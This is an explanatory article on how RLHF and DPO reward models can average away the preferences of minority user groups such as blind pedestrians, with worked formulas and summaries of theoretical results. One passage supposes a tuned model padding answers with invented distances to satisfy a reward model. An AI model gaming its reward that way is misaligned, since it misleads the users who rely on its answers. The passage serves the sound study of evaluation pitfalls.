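# Whether generic reward models misrepresent specialised user groups in preference tuning

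## How preference tuning works and what misrepresenting a group means

Preference tuning is a stage of training in which developers adjust a language model towards the answers people prefer. It follows the much larger stage in which the model learns to predict text, and it shapes the tone, length, format and content of replies. The best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), uses a second model, the reward model, which learns from people's choices how to score answers. A generic reward model learns from a general pool of annotators and has no information about who will read the answer. It can suit most users and still misjudge the preferences of a particular group, such as blind people, readers with intellectual disabilities or teachers. It is an empirical question how often this happens, whether direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward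 model, serves such groups better, and whether any gain remains when real members of the group test the model.

Suppose someone sends an assistant a photograph of a street and asks what lies ahead. The assistant could describe late sun on brick façades, café tables and a red car gleaming at the kerb (A), or it could report that a car blocks the right half of the pavement about four metres ahead and that the left half is clear (B). A sighted annotator at a desk may well choose A, while a blind pedestrian who has to get past the car has good reason to choose B. The example is invented, but the difference in preference has some support. *Are Large Vision-Language Models Ready to Guide Blind and Low-Vision Individuals?* (Kim, An and colleagues, 2025) reports that six blind or low-vision participants favoured concrete directions and distances over general warnings.

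### From text prediction to a tuned model

A pretrained model continues text. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a model that, given a question about the capital of France, may continue with the same question about Germany and Italy. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train the model on prompts paired with good answers, still by predicting the next word, until it replies to requests instead of extending them. The resulting model usually becomes the reference model, a fixed model that preference tuning should not move too far from. At this stage the model can describe the street, and over repeated attempts it will produce some descriptions like A and some like B.

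People often find it easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one for SFT. Developers therefore sample two answers to the same prompt, show both to an annotator and record the choice. The standard record, called a preference pair, contains the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected one, but has no field for who made the choice. OpenAI's InstructGPT, the 2022 model that set the standard recipe, used comparisons on 33,000 prompts for its reward model. Tülu 3, an open recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, used about a million pairs, according to Lambert. Some interfaces also have annotators rate how much better the chosen answer is, on a scale of five or eight points, though developers commonly reduce the rating to a plain choice before training.

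To turn choices into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model. Every answer has a score r, and the chance that a person prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ converts the difference between two answers' scores into the probability that one is preferred to the other. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of two points gives 88%. Because only the difference matters, adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. The formula contains one score per answer and no term for the person judging it. When the sighted annotator picks A and the blind pedestrian picks B, the formula can treat their disagreement only as noise around a shared opinion. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues,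 2026), a survey that treats preference tuning as a kind of voting, points out that the standard method implicitly assumes annotators are interchangeable.

The reward model itself is usually a copy of the SFT model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number. Training adjusts it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising this loss, averaged over all pairs:

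loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

Here x is the prompt. Suppose the reward model currently scores A one point above B. The loss is 0.31 on a pair where the annotator chose A and 1.31 on a pair where the annotator chose B. A pair of the second kind changes the scores more, but A stays ahead if pairs of the first kind are far more common.

In the last step the language model writes answers to a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring answers more probable. The objective has two parts:

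maximise: average r(x, y) − β × KL(tuned model ‖ reference model)

The average is over prompts x and the answers y that the tuned model writes. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the tuned model's probabilities have moved from those of the reference model, and β sets how strongly this movement is penalised. According to *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), the penalty keeps the model near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. It also preserves variety, so that the model does not collapse into a few high-scoring answers.

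The same paper introduced DPO, which has the same objective but doesn't need a separate reward model or a reinforcement learning loop. Developers train the language model directly on the preference pairs, raising the probability of chosen answers relative to rejected ones. The reward is implicit and equals β times the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's probability under the trained model to its probability under the reference model. DPO still relies on the Bradley–Terry assumption and the preference pairs, so it also lacks whatever the pairs fail to record about the people who made them.

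### Three faults and their remedies

A reward model misrepresents a group when its ranking of answers differs from the members' own ranking in a consistent direction, such as when it puts A above B in hundreds of street scenes for people who need B. Scattered mistakes are ordinary error. Three different faults can produce the same wrong ranking, and a remedy for one may not fix another.

The simplest fault is that the wrong people supplied the labels. If every annotator was sighted, the data contain no blind person's choice of B, and no later adjustment can recover it. Annotator pools have often been narrow. Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023), in *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning*, reviewed 95 papers from the field's early years and found that most relied on fewer than 100 people to guide or evaluate a model, overwhelmingly English-speaking crowdworkers in the United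 States. In one influential dataset, 20 people gave 80% of the feedback. Cost now favours labels from AI models. Lambert puts a human preference label in 2026 at a dollar or more and an AI label at under a cent. His rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels are consistent but more biased. Consistent bias is more dangerous than noise for a small group, because collecting more labels does not average it out.

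The remedy is to recruit members of the group. Asking sighted annotators to imagine being blind is a poor substitute because, as Kirk and colleagues warn, raters may misjudge how another person would apply that person's own values. The right annotator also depends on the question. Sighted people can check from the photograph whether the car is four metres ahead, but they have no special standing to judge whether the sentence helps someone with a cane. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes annotators who extend the designers' own judgement, annotators who provide evidence about some fact, and annotators who have authority because they represent a population. He recommends splitting a labelling task into its dimensions and choosing annotators for each. Here, sighted annotators would judge accuracy and blind annotators would judge usefulness.

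Averaging is a separate fault that can occur even when recruitment went well. Suppose nine in ten annotators are sighted and choose A, and the tenth is blind and chooses B. A reward model free to fit these data will score A about 2.2 points above B, where σ gives 0.9. It then predicts a 90% chance that a blind pedestrian prefers A, although every blind annotator chose B. Tuning can widen the gap. If the reference model wrote A and B equally often and β is 0.5, the model that best meets the tuning objective writes A 81 times for every B. Some developers take a majority vote on each pair before training, which removes the tenth annotator's choice altogether. Halpern and colleagues find this practice in many prominent systems. The same thing happens to milder differences of taste. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, a 2026 position paper,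 gives the example of annotators who split 60/40 between liking direct answers and liking caveats, after which the model optimises for directness.

Recruiting more annotators from a smaller group does not stop training from averaging that group's preferences with everyone else's. With equal numbers of sighted and blind annotators, the best-fitting lead is zero, so tuning leaves the proportions of A and B where the reference model had them, and both kinds of user get the wrong description half the time. Developers have to change how training combines the labels. They can weight the smaller group's pairs, fit separate reward models, or train a general one further on the group's own choices, as *PAFO* (2026) does for minority users. Each option requires a record of which group an annotator belongs to. Having many annotators from a group also does not guarantee that models will match its judgements.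 In *The Ghost Annotator* (2026), a study of content moderation, the models matched the largest demographic group in the annotator pool, 169 people, least well. The study hypothesises that the mismatch comes from a bias the models had before they were trained for the task.

The last fault is that the model lacks information about the user when it responds. It may be able to write B, and may do so as soon as the user mentions being blind, but the request doesn't include that fact. The remedy is to supply it through a line in the prompt, a stored profile or a sample of the user's earlier choices. *FSPO* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) uses earlier choices. It keeps an identifier for whoever made each choice and trains the model to infer what a new user wants from a handful of that user's preferences. Such information is useful only if the model has learned in training how to use it. According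 to *PAFO*, even a reward model that sees each user's history tends to learn the majority's preferences when the majority dominates its training data.

Adding "I am blind and walking" to the request and comparing the scores again helps to tell the faults apart. If B now scores higher, the model lacked information. If A still scores higher, the fault is in the labels or in how training combined them, and only the annotation records can show which. Those records are often missing. Of the 50 papers on large language models in the review by Kirk and colleagues, nine documented their annotators well. The three faults can also recur within a group. Blind pedestrians differ in their mobility aids, experience and preferred level of detail, so a model tuned to "the blind user" may lose some of their preferences in the average.

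### What different kinds of evidence can show

Under its stated assumptions, the arithmetic above proves that a single score cannot fit two groups that make opposite choices on the same pair. It does not measure how often or how strongly real groups disagree in this way.

An audit compares an existing reward model's scores with the judgements of different groups, as in *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025), which examines whose opinions reward models reward. An audit can show that a reward model in use ranks A above B when blind respondents prefer B. It cannot by itself identify which fault caused the mismatch, and it does not measure the tuned model's behaviour. Halpern and colleagues stress that a reward model with good properties need not produce a language model with the same properties.

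In a training experiment, a researcher can change the source of the labels, or replace RLHF with DPO, while holding everything else fixed, and so attribute the difference in output to that change. Most of these experiments measure the output automatically, so they don't show whether members of the group would notice an improvement. Studies with group members do test this, but usually with few people and in an artificial setting. Field data come from real use over time, with real consequences, but users choose whether to take part and products change for many reasons at once, so it is hard to isolate the effect of preference tuning.

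What a study measures matters as much as its design. The weakest measure in common use is agreement with stored preferences. Researchers hold back some preference pairs and count how often the reward model ranks them as the annotators did. This tests the reward model only on existing answers, whereas tuning pushes the language model to write new answers that score well. For example, a reward model could predict blind annotators' choices accurately because it has learned that they prefer answers that include distances. A language model tuned against it might then put a distance in every sentence, including invented ones, and researchers could not detect this from agreement on the stored pairs.

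Having a group member judge new output closes that gap, because that person evaluates what the tuned model actually writes. Simulated users, which are language models told to judge as a described person would, close it only partly. Singh and colleagues report that their personalised answers beat unpersonalised ones in 87% of comparisons with synthetic users and in 70% with real people. The synthetic-user figure averages three kinds of task while the other covers only one, so the 17-point difference can't be attributed to simulation alone, but the result with real people is still the one to rely on.

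Even a group member's approval doesn't show that a description of the street scene would help them reach the corner without hitting the car. Someone who reads "four metres ahead" in a quiet room may like its precision, then be unable to tell on the pavement when they have walked four metres. Participants in *Generating Contextually-Relevant Navigation Instructions for Blind and Low Vision People* (2024) had this complaint about instructions that gave a precise number of feet, whereas Kim and colleagues' participants had asked for distances in metres or steps. Neither preference shows which wording gets people past the car more safely. A blind reader also cannot check the description against the photograph, so they may rate a confident sentence with the wrong distance as highly as a correct one. To measure whether a description helps, researchers have to record collisions, wrong turns, time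 taken and requests for help during the walk.

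## What theory says about one reward function for groups that disagree

In the street example, every sighted annotator chose A and every blind annotator chose B. Most annotators, though, favour one answer but sometimes pick the other, and how often they do so gives some indication of how strongly they feel. A single reward function loses part of this information when it combines groups, and theorists have worked out how much worse off this can leave a group, or the whole population.

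### What a pooled fit learns

Consider two answers, X and Y, and a pool of annotators in which 80% pick X nine times in ten and the other 20% pick Y nine times in ten. As in the street example, a 90% choice rate corresponds to a lead of log(0.9 / 0.1) = 2.20 points. X therefore leads by 2.20 points for the majority and trails by 2.20 for the minority. A generic reward model has only the pooled choices to fit:

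share choosing X = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

learned gap = log(0.74 / 0.26) = 1.05

The learned gap is about half the majority's true gap, and it has the wrong sign for the minority. More labels from the same pool won't change the learned gap, because 74% is the correct pooled rate.

If the reference model wrote X and Y equally often and β is 0.5, the model that best meets the tuning objective writes X 89% of the time. A model tuned on the minority's choices alone would write X about 1% of the time. Preference tuning leaves the minority worse off, since it now gets the answer it wants 11% of the time instead of 50%. The majority loses much less, since a model tuned on its choices alone would write X 99% of the time.

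Pooling picks the answer with the higher average utility here (utility is how much an answer is worth to a person). Averaged over everyone, X leads by 0.8 × 2.20 − 0.2 × 2.20 = 1.32 points. But in other cases pooling can pick the answer with the lower average utility. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a chatbot that helps school students apply to college. The company asks its customers whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most customers come from richer families and would rather read something else, so RLHF trains the chatbot to leave the advice out. The majority gains slightly, while poorer students lose information they need to work out whether they can afford college. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with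 Variational Preference Learning*, cite this work in warning that a majority's weak preference can override severe harm to a minority.

As an invented example, suppose 85% of users prefer to leave the advice out 60% of the time, and the other 15% want it included 95% of the time. Those rates correspond to reward gaps of 0.405 points for the first group and 2.944 points for the second.

share preferring omission = 0.85 × 0.60 + 0.15 × 0.05 = 0.5175

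learned gap = log(0.5175 / 0.4825) = 0.07 in favour of omission

average utility gap = 0.15 × 2.944 − 0.85 × 0.405 = 0.10 in favour of inclusion

The minority's preference is about seven times as strong as the majority's, but it moves the choice rate only 4.5 times as far from 50%, because σ flattens out as it nears 100%. Pooling averages the choice rates, so the minority's preference counts for less than it should. Tuning then magnifies this small error. With β at 0.1 and a reference model that included the advice half the time, the tuned model leaves the advice out twice as often as it includes it.

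This calculation treats how consistently someone picks an answer as a measure of how strongly they prefer it. Someone who picks the same answer 95% of the time may care a great deal, or may just find the comparison easy. Most of the results below on average utility make a similar assumption, that the same difference in utility makes everyone equally consistent.

### Pooled comparisons as a Borda count

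Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that affects an annotator's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as income in the admissions example. They prove that a Bradley–Terry model fit to data with hidden context ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average probability of beating another answer drawn from those under comparison.

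Halpern and colleagues' version of the proof takes only a few lines. At the minimum of the training loss, no small change to an answer's score can reduce the loss, so the answer's predicted win rate, averaged over its opponents, must equal its actual average win rate. The predicted rate rises with the score, so the answer that wins more often must have the higher score. Ernst Zermelo used the same identity in 1929 to rate players in tournaments.

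The Borda count is the share of votes when there are two answers, but it tends to favour compromises when there are three or more. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that DPO follows the same rule and gives an example in which three equally common types of reader score summaries of different lengths. The first type gives long summaries 4 points, medium ones 1 and short ones 0. The second gives short summaries 4, medium ones 1 and long ones 0. The third gives medium summaries 1 and the others 0. Short and long summaries each average 1.33 points and medium ones average 1, yet medium summaries win 50.3% of their comparisons with each of the other lengths. The pooled fit therefore ranks medium summaries first, although no type of reader gives them more than 1 point.

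The ranking also depends on which answers the developer includes in the comparisons. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, a third answer that is best for neither type of user makes up 2% of the sampled answers. Raising its share to 4% reverses the order of the two leading answers, even with unlimited data. Halpern and colleagues report that near-copies can have a similar effect. If a model writes twenty paraphrases of the scenic street description and only one version of the description about the blocked pavement, the scores of both depend partly on that ratio.

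People can disagree without causing the misranking. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the Borda count orders answers by average utility when people's deviations from that average are independent across answers and follow the same distribution for each one. The misranking arises when strong feelings concentrate on particular answers, as with the financial-aid advice. The researchers also see a benefit in giving extreme preferences less weight, because a system that catered to whoever felt most strongly could be dangerous.

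If the comparisons are anonymous, no fitting method can solve the problem in general. An even split between X and Y could come from people who don't care or from two camps with strong opposing views, and the data would look the same. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that, under certain structural conditions, two comparisons from each annotator are enough to identify the mix of types in the population. Developers would need to record which choices came from the same person, but nothing else about them. Taking a majority vote on each pair discards even more information. In the admissions example, it turns a 51.75% share into a clear win for omission.

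All of this assumes that each answer's score can be adjusted independently. A real reward model computes every score from shared parameters, so fitting one comparison can worsen the fit to another. Halpern and colleagues cite a proof that a reward function built as a weighted sum of fixed features can rank one answer below another even when every annotator prefers the first. A group's preferred answer can therefore lose even when annotators outside the group prefer it too.

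### A lower bound on one group's loss

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, prove a result about the loss to a particular group. They take the tuning objective, average reward minus the KL penalty, and compute it with the group's own reward. The alignment gap is the difference between what a model tuned for that group alone would achieve and what the pooled model achieves. In the first example above, with β at 0.5, the gap comes to 1.79 for the minority and 0.07 for the majority. The theorem gives a minimum for the gap:

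gap for group u ≥ [λ / (64 β² L)] × ε(1 − η) / D²

η is the group's share of the annotators, and ε measures how distinctive the group's preferences are. D is an upper bound on the size of the features the reward model uses to compute its scores, λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the feature matrix, and L is a constant from the tuning objective.

When there are only two groups, the term ε(1 − η) for a single pair of answers is the distance between a group's own choice rate and the pooled rate. Here ε is the difference between the two groups' choice rates, which is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 in the first example. The minority's term is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, the distance between its 10% rate for X and the pooled 74%. The majority's term is 0.16, the distance from 90% to 74%. The bound grows with this distance. The proof sketch squares a distance of this kind, which would suggest ε²(1 − η)² instead of the printed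 term, so the exact form needs some caution. Both versions grow when a group is more distinctive or supplies a smaller share of the labels.

The bound assumes that the reward is a linear function of fixed features, that the data are unlimited and that tuning reaches the exact optimum. With more than two groups, ε is positive only if the group in question is further from some comparison group than every other group is, so a group whose preferences fall between those of its neighbours may get no bound. The constants are unknown for real models, so nobody can use the formula to calculate how many bad answers to expect.

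Chakraborty and colleagues call this an impossibility result. It rules out a single model that is ideal for every group, but a single model may still be good enough for all of them. They propose tuning for whichever group currently fares worst. Shirali and colleagues object in principle to such objectives, because comparisons determine a person's scores only up to an added constant, so choices alone can't show which group is worst off. They prove that, under mild conditions, only a weighted sum of the groups' rewards gives the same ranking for every set of rewards that fits the data. They argue for the plain average because any other weighting would count people unequally.

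### How far average utility can fall

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, also judge tuning methods by average utility. They give every answer a utility between 0 and 1 for each user, and assume that a user picks X over Y with probability σ(s × (utility of X − utility of Y)), where s measures how reliably choices follow utility. A user whose utility is 1 for X and 0 for Y still picks Y 27% of the time at s = 1, but less than 1% of the time at s = 5. For a given population, they divide the best average utility that any permitted model could achieve by the average utility of the tuned model. A method's distortion is the largest value of this ratio over all possible populations. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and 2 means that average utility may be as low as half of what was possible.

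Some distortion is unavoidable. If each user supplies one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(s / 2) × (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s))

This is 1.08 at s = 1 and 2.53 at s = 5. The proof relies on a small minority with strong preferences. In an example with s = 5, 1% of users get full utility from one special answer and none from the rest. The other 99% get no utility from the special answer and 0.004 from each of the others. Every answer wins half of its comparisons, so no method can pick out the special one, although its average utility is about 2.5 times that of any other.

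Nash learning from human feedback, which uses win rates instead of scores, achieves this minimum. The method is designed to find a model whose answers are at least as likely to win as to lose against those of any other permitted model. RLHF has higher distortion, at least about s for large s when the tuned model may differ freely from the reference model. When the tuned model has to stay close to the reference model, the distortion can grow exponentially with s.

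The exponential case needs an unusual set-up. In one example, there are three answers and s is 10. Almost all users get a utility of 1 from answer C, 0.1 from A and 0 from B, while two users in 10,000 want only B. Nearly all the comparisons involve C, but the reference model almost never writes it, so in practice tuning can only shift the model between A and B. Both lose to C nearly every time, but the few users who want B give it slightly more wins than A. RLHF then favours B, even though its average utility is 500 times lower than A's. Here a tiny minority overrides nearly everyone else, so high distortion doesn't always mean that a majority has overridden a small group.

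*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026), a reply that shares an author with the original paper, traces the exponential loss to this mismatch between the comparisons and the reference model. It analyses RLHF with reward clipping, which caps extreme scores, and finds that distortion grows roughly as s × B in a representative range of penalty strengths. B is an upper limit on the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's frequency in the comparisons and its frequency in the reference model's output. When the two frequencies match, distortion grows only in proportion to s, which is the best possible rate up to a constant factor. Developers should come close to this condition if they collect comparisons between the reference model's own answers, but may not if they reuse published comparisons between other models' answers.

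The lay summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* concludes that RLHF does not usually break down just because users have diverse preferences. According to the summary, RLHF in the matched case is nearly as useful on average as the best possible model. This is more favourable than the formula, under which even an optimal method may deliver only 40% of the best average utility in the worst case at s = 5. Still, the reply removes the most alarming result, under a condition that developers can check.

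### Good averages and badly served groups

None of these guarantees protects a small group, because average utility can be at its maximum while the group gets none. Suppose 90% of users get a utility of 1 from answer X and 0 from answer Y, and the other 10% get the reverse. A model that always writes X gives an average utility of 0.9. No single model can do better, so the distortion is 1, but a tenth of users get a useless answer every time. RLHF can therefore be a decent utilitarian aligner, as the reply's subtitle puts it, and still consistently fail blind users.

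Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, begin with this weakness. If the system knows which group a user belongs to, it can give X to one group and Y to the other, and everyone gets a utility of 1. Overlapping groups make this harder, since a blind teacher belongs to two groups but receives one answer. Their algorithm learns a single model that takes group membership into account. With enough data, it achieves the best possible worst-case distortion for every listed group at once, where each group's distortion is measured against the best single model for that group. The guarantee improves when a group's members agree. If nearly all of them share a favourite answer, and the limit on how far the model can move from the reference model allows it to give that answer every time, the group's distortion approaches 1.

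They tested the algorithm on people's ratings of four coffees, from which they simulated one comparison per person. Distortion in the worst-served group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning without group information. Choosing between four coffees is far simpler than choosing between open-ended answers, so the result mainly shows that the gain isn't confined to worst cases. The method also requires each person's group membership in training and in use. Precision for a group depends on how many comparisons its own members supply, so reaching a given precision for a group that makes up 1% of users takes about 100 times as many comparisons in total as reaching it for the whole population.

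### The case against aggregation

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* goes further and argues that developers should abandon a single aggregated reward. It cites Arrow's impossibility theorem, which proves that no method of combining individual rankings can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions at once. The paper uses the theorem only as motivation, conceding that it doesn't transfer directly to RLHF, which fits continuous scores. In RLHF too, though, any way of combining conflicting preferences favours some people over others, and this includes averaging, even if the developer never thought of it as a choice.

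The argument is strongest when users differ in several ways at once. If 60% of people take the majority side on each of five unrelated questions of style, only 8% take it on all five, so a model that always follows the majority gets at least one of them wrong for the other 92%. Personalisation also need not make the majority worse off, because a model can adapt its answers to one user and leave everyone else's unchanged. The paper calls this a Pareto improvement, meaning that some people gain and nobody loses. If that is right, there is little reason to average users' preferences beyond convenience.

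The theorems support part of this. The paper's phrase for a reward that suits almost nobody, "preference mediocrity", fits the medium-length summary well. Poddar and colleagues observed something similar in a simulated maze, where an agent trained on the pooled choices of users with different goals ended up at a place that none of them wanted. In the first example of this section, though, 80% of the annotators got nearly everything they wanted. The 92% figure also counts a slight mismatch in tone the same as an unusable answer. What a group loses depends on how far its preferences differ from everyone else's, and the first example changes considerably when only the minority's preference varies:

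| Minority picks X | Pooled rate for X | Learned gap | Minority's true gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the time | 74% | +1.05 | −2.20 |
| 45% of the time | 81% | +1.45 | −0.20 |
| 70% of the time | 86% | +1.82 | +0.85 |

When the minority picks X 45% of the time, the reward model still ranks the answers wrongly for it, but the minority's preference for Y is eleven times weaker than before, so each wrong answer is only slightly worse for it. At 70%, the model ranks the answers correctly and gets only the size of the gap between their rewards wrong. All three minorities differ from the majority, but only the first would benefit much from its own reward model.

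The claim that nobody loses also depends on knowing what each group wants. If 10,000 people compare the same two answers and 100 of them belong to a small group, the group's measured choice rate has a standard error of about five percentage points. If its true rate is within a point or two of everyone else's, the pooled rate will usually be the better estimate, and a model fitted to the group alone would mostly fit noise. If the difference is 64 points, as in the first row of the table, 100 comparisons are more than enough to detect it. Personalisation is therefore most reliable for the groups that pooling harms most, provided their members have supplied labels.

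The harm from hidden context also depends on how much a request reveals about the user. A teacher who asks for a lesson plan for nine-year-olds reveals a good deal. If teachers judged the answers to such requests, pooling the labels mostly averages teachers with other teachers. By contrast, a blind pedestrian's photograph of a street may look just like a sighted tourist's. Theory therefore predicts the greatest harm for groups that send the same requests as other people, strongly prefer different answers and supply few of the labels.

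## Training without a reward model, in theory and in direct comparisons

If a generic reward model misjudges a group, the simplest response is to train without one, as DPO does. The derivation of DPO shows how the policy takes over the reward model's role and why a majority's choices can still outweigh a minority's.

### From the tuning objective to the DPO loss

Rafailov and colleagues begin with the RLHF objective, average reward minus the KL penalty weighted by β. Suppose for the moment that developers know the reward r(x, y) of every answer, and that the language model can give its answers any probabilities at all. The best model, π*, then has an exact formula:

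π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

π_ref(y | x) is the probability that the reference model answers prompt x with y. The optimal model multiplies it by a factor that rises exponentially with the reward. Z(x) is the sum of these products over all answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the reference model writes two answers equally often, one has a reward one point higher, and β is 0.5. The better answer's factor is then e² ≈ 7.4 times the other's, so the optimal model writes it 88% of the time.

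No other model does better than π*. For any model π, the objective on prompt x equals β log Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the KL divergence is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise.

Developers can't use the formula directly, because Z(x) is a sum over every text the model could write. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), there are 10^500 possible answers of 100 tokens. RLHF avoids the sum by having the model write answers and reinforcing those that score well. DPO rearranges the formula instead, so that it gives the reward in terms of the optimal model:

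r(x, y) = β log [π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

The term with Z(x) is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it cancels from the difference between two rewards in the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(β log [π*(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₁ | x)] − β log [π*(y₂ | x) / π_ref(y₂ | x)])

What remains is a formula for people's choices that contains only two language models. DPO replaces the unknown π* with the model in training, π, and adjusts it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible:

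loss = −log σ(β log [π(chosen | x) / π_ref(chosen | x)] − β log [π(rejected | x) / π_ref(rejected | x)])

This is the reward model's loss with the implicit reward in place of the score. Training starts with π equal to π_ref, so every implicit reward is zero and the loss on each pair is log 2, or 0.69. Each step raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with more weight on pairs the model currently gets more wrong. A pair with equal implicit rewards gets a weight of 0.5, while a pair the model already orders correctly by a margin of three points gets 0.05. Rafailov and colleagues report that a version without this weighting can make the model's output degenerate.

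### The same pairs, the same optimum

In the pooled example from the previous section, where 74% of choices favour answer X and a minority prefers Y, a reward model learns a lead of 1.05 points for X. The DPO loss on the same choices is lowest when the implicit reward has the same lead, which equals β times the logarithm of the factor by which training multiplies the odds of X against Y. With β at 0.1, the factor is therefore

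exp(1.046 / 0.1) = (0.74 / 0.26)^10 ≈ 35,000

RLHF reaches the same number when reinforcement learning applies the gap between the reward model's scores for X and Y. If the reference model wrote the two answers equally often, a model trained by either method writes X about 35,000 times for every time it writes Y. If the reference model wrote Y 99% of the time, the trained model would still write X 99.7% of the time.

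Removing the reward model therefore does not prevent averaging, but changing whose choices go into training can. When trained only on the minority's pairs, where 90% of choices favour Y, both methods multiply the odds of Y by 9^10, or about 3.5 billion.

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that training with and without a reward model has the same optimum for any number of preference pairs, if the reward model and the language model can express the same set of reward functions and training finds the exact optimum. When training uses a reference model, the proof also requires that the language model can represent the optimal probabilities. The proof makes RLHF's extra step look wasteful, since a reward model can lose information from the pairs but cannot add any.

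### What DPO offers a small community

An organisation of blind people might have 2,000 preference pairs from its members and one rented machine. If it doubts that 2,000 pairs are enough to train a good reward model, it may borrow a public one trained mostly on the preferences of sighted annotators. Reinforcement learning would then push the language model towards what those annotators liked. With DPO, the only preferences used in tuning would be the members' own. A German text simplification project used DPO in this way, with the choices of readers with intellectual disabilities.

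DPO also takes less computation. The usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), uses four models: the language model in training, the reference model, the reward model and a critic that predicts how much reward to expect. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) notes that the critic requires extra memory and computation. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does without the critic by comparing the reward for each of several answers to the same prompt with their average reward. DPO needs only the language model and the reference model, and it avoids the slow step of generating new answers during training. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a theoretical comparison of preference-tuning methods with a guide for practitioners, advises developers to choose PPO only if they can afford four to eight times the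 training cost.

DPO also lets the organisation gather its members' choices in a single round. RLHF can do the same, with the reward model scoring later answers in the members' place, which limits how much of their time DPO saves. But with RLHF, the organisation would have to check whether the reward model's scores still match the members' choices as the language model's answers change. A DPO-tuned language model also needs testing with members, but there is no separate reward model to test.

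### What DPO gives up

During RLHF, the reward model scores answers that the language model has just written. If tuning starts to produce a new fault, such as an invented distance in every sentence, an accurate reward model can give those answers lower scores. DPO trains on a fixed set of answers, with no feedback on what the model writes as tuning proceeds.

DPO depends more than RLHF on what the preference pairs cover. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) proves that every model RLHF can produce from a set of pairs also minimises the DPO loss, but that RLHF can't produce every model that minimises the DPO loss. In the paper's example, the reference model writes each of two answers half the time and never writes a third. In the only preference pair, the first answer is preferred to the second. The DPO loss reaches its minimum once the model stops writing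 the second answer, so a model that writes the first answer 10% of the time and the third 90% of the time counts as optimal. RLHF can't produce that model, because the KL penalty rules out any answer that the reference model never gives.

The same thing can happen with answers that the reference model does write. Suppose it describes a street in style A 40% of the time, in style B 40% and in style C 20%, and that blind members have compared only A with B. They chose B nine times in ten, and β is 0.5, so the DPO loss is lowest when the model writes B 81 times for every A, whether it writes C 20% of the time or 92%. A reward model can also misjudge C, since it has no pairs that include C, but the KL penalty in RLHF applies to whatever the model writes and so discourages a large increase in C. Xu and colleagues saw this difference in a small simulation with eight prompts and eight possible answers.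 DPO raised the probability of one answer missing from the preference data from 0.11 to 0.23, while PPO kept such answers rare.

The result of DPO also depends on how often each pair of answers appears in the training data. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show that DPO can make a model worse even with unlimited, noise-free labels on every pair. This happens because a language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible prompts and answers, so it can't set every probability independently. DPO therefore finds only the closest available fit, and the most common comparisons have the most influence on that fit.

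Their example has three answers and a model with a single adjustable parameter. Applied to street descriptions, the best answer names the obstacle and the clear side (2 points), a passable one names only the obstacle (1 point), and a scenic one is useless (0 points). The model starts by writing each a third of the time. Raising the parameter makes the passable description more common and the best one rarer. If nearly all the pairs compare the passable description with the scenic one, DPO raises the parameter to fit them. With β at 1, the best description falls from 33% of answers to 9%, and the average reward drops from 1 to 0.85. RLHF with an accurate reward model would have lowered the parameter, and so would DPO if most pairs had compared the best description with the passable one.

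A model with one parameter is an extreme case, but a community would create the same kind of imbalance if it collected its pairs by setting good answers against obviously bad ones. Gopalan and colleagues propose a modified loss, AuxDPO, which gives each answer in the data an extra adjustable term to absorb what the language model can't fit. They trained Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, on general preference data and tested it on multiple-choice questions from a different dataset. Accuracy rose from 25% to 27% with ordinary DPO and to 39% with AuxDPO. They did not include RLHF in the test.

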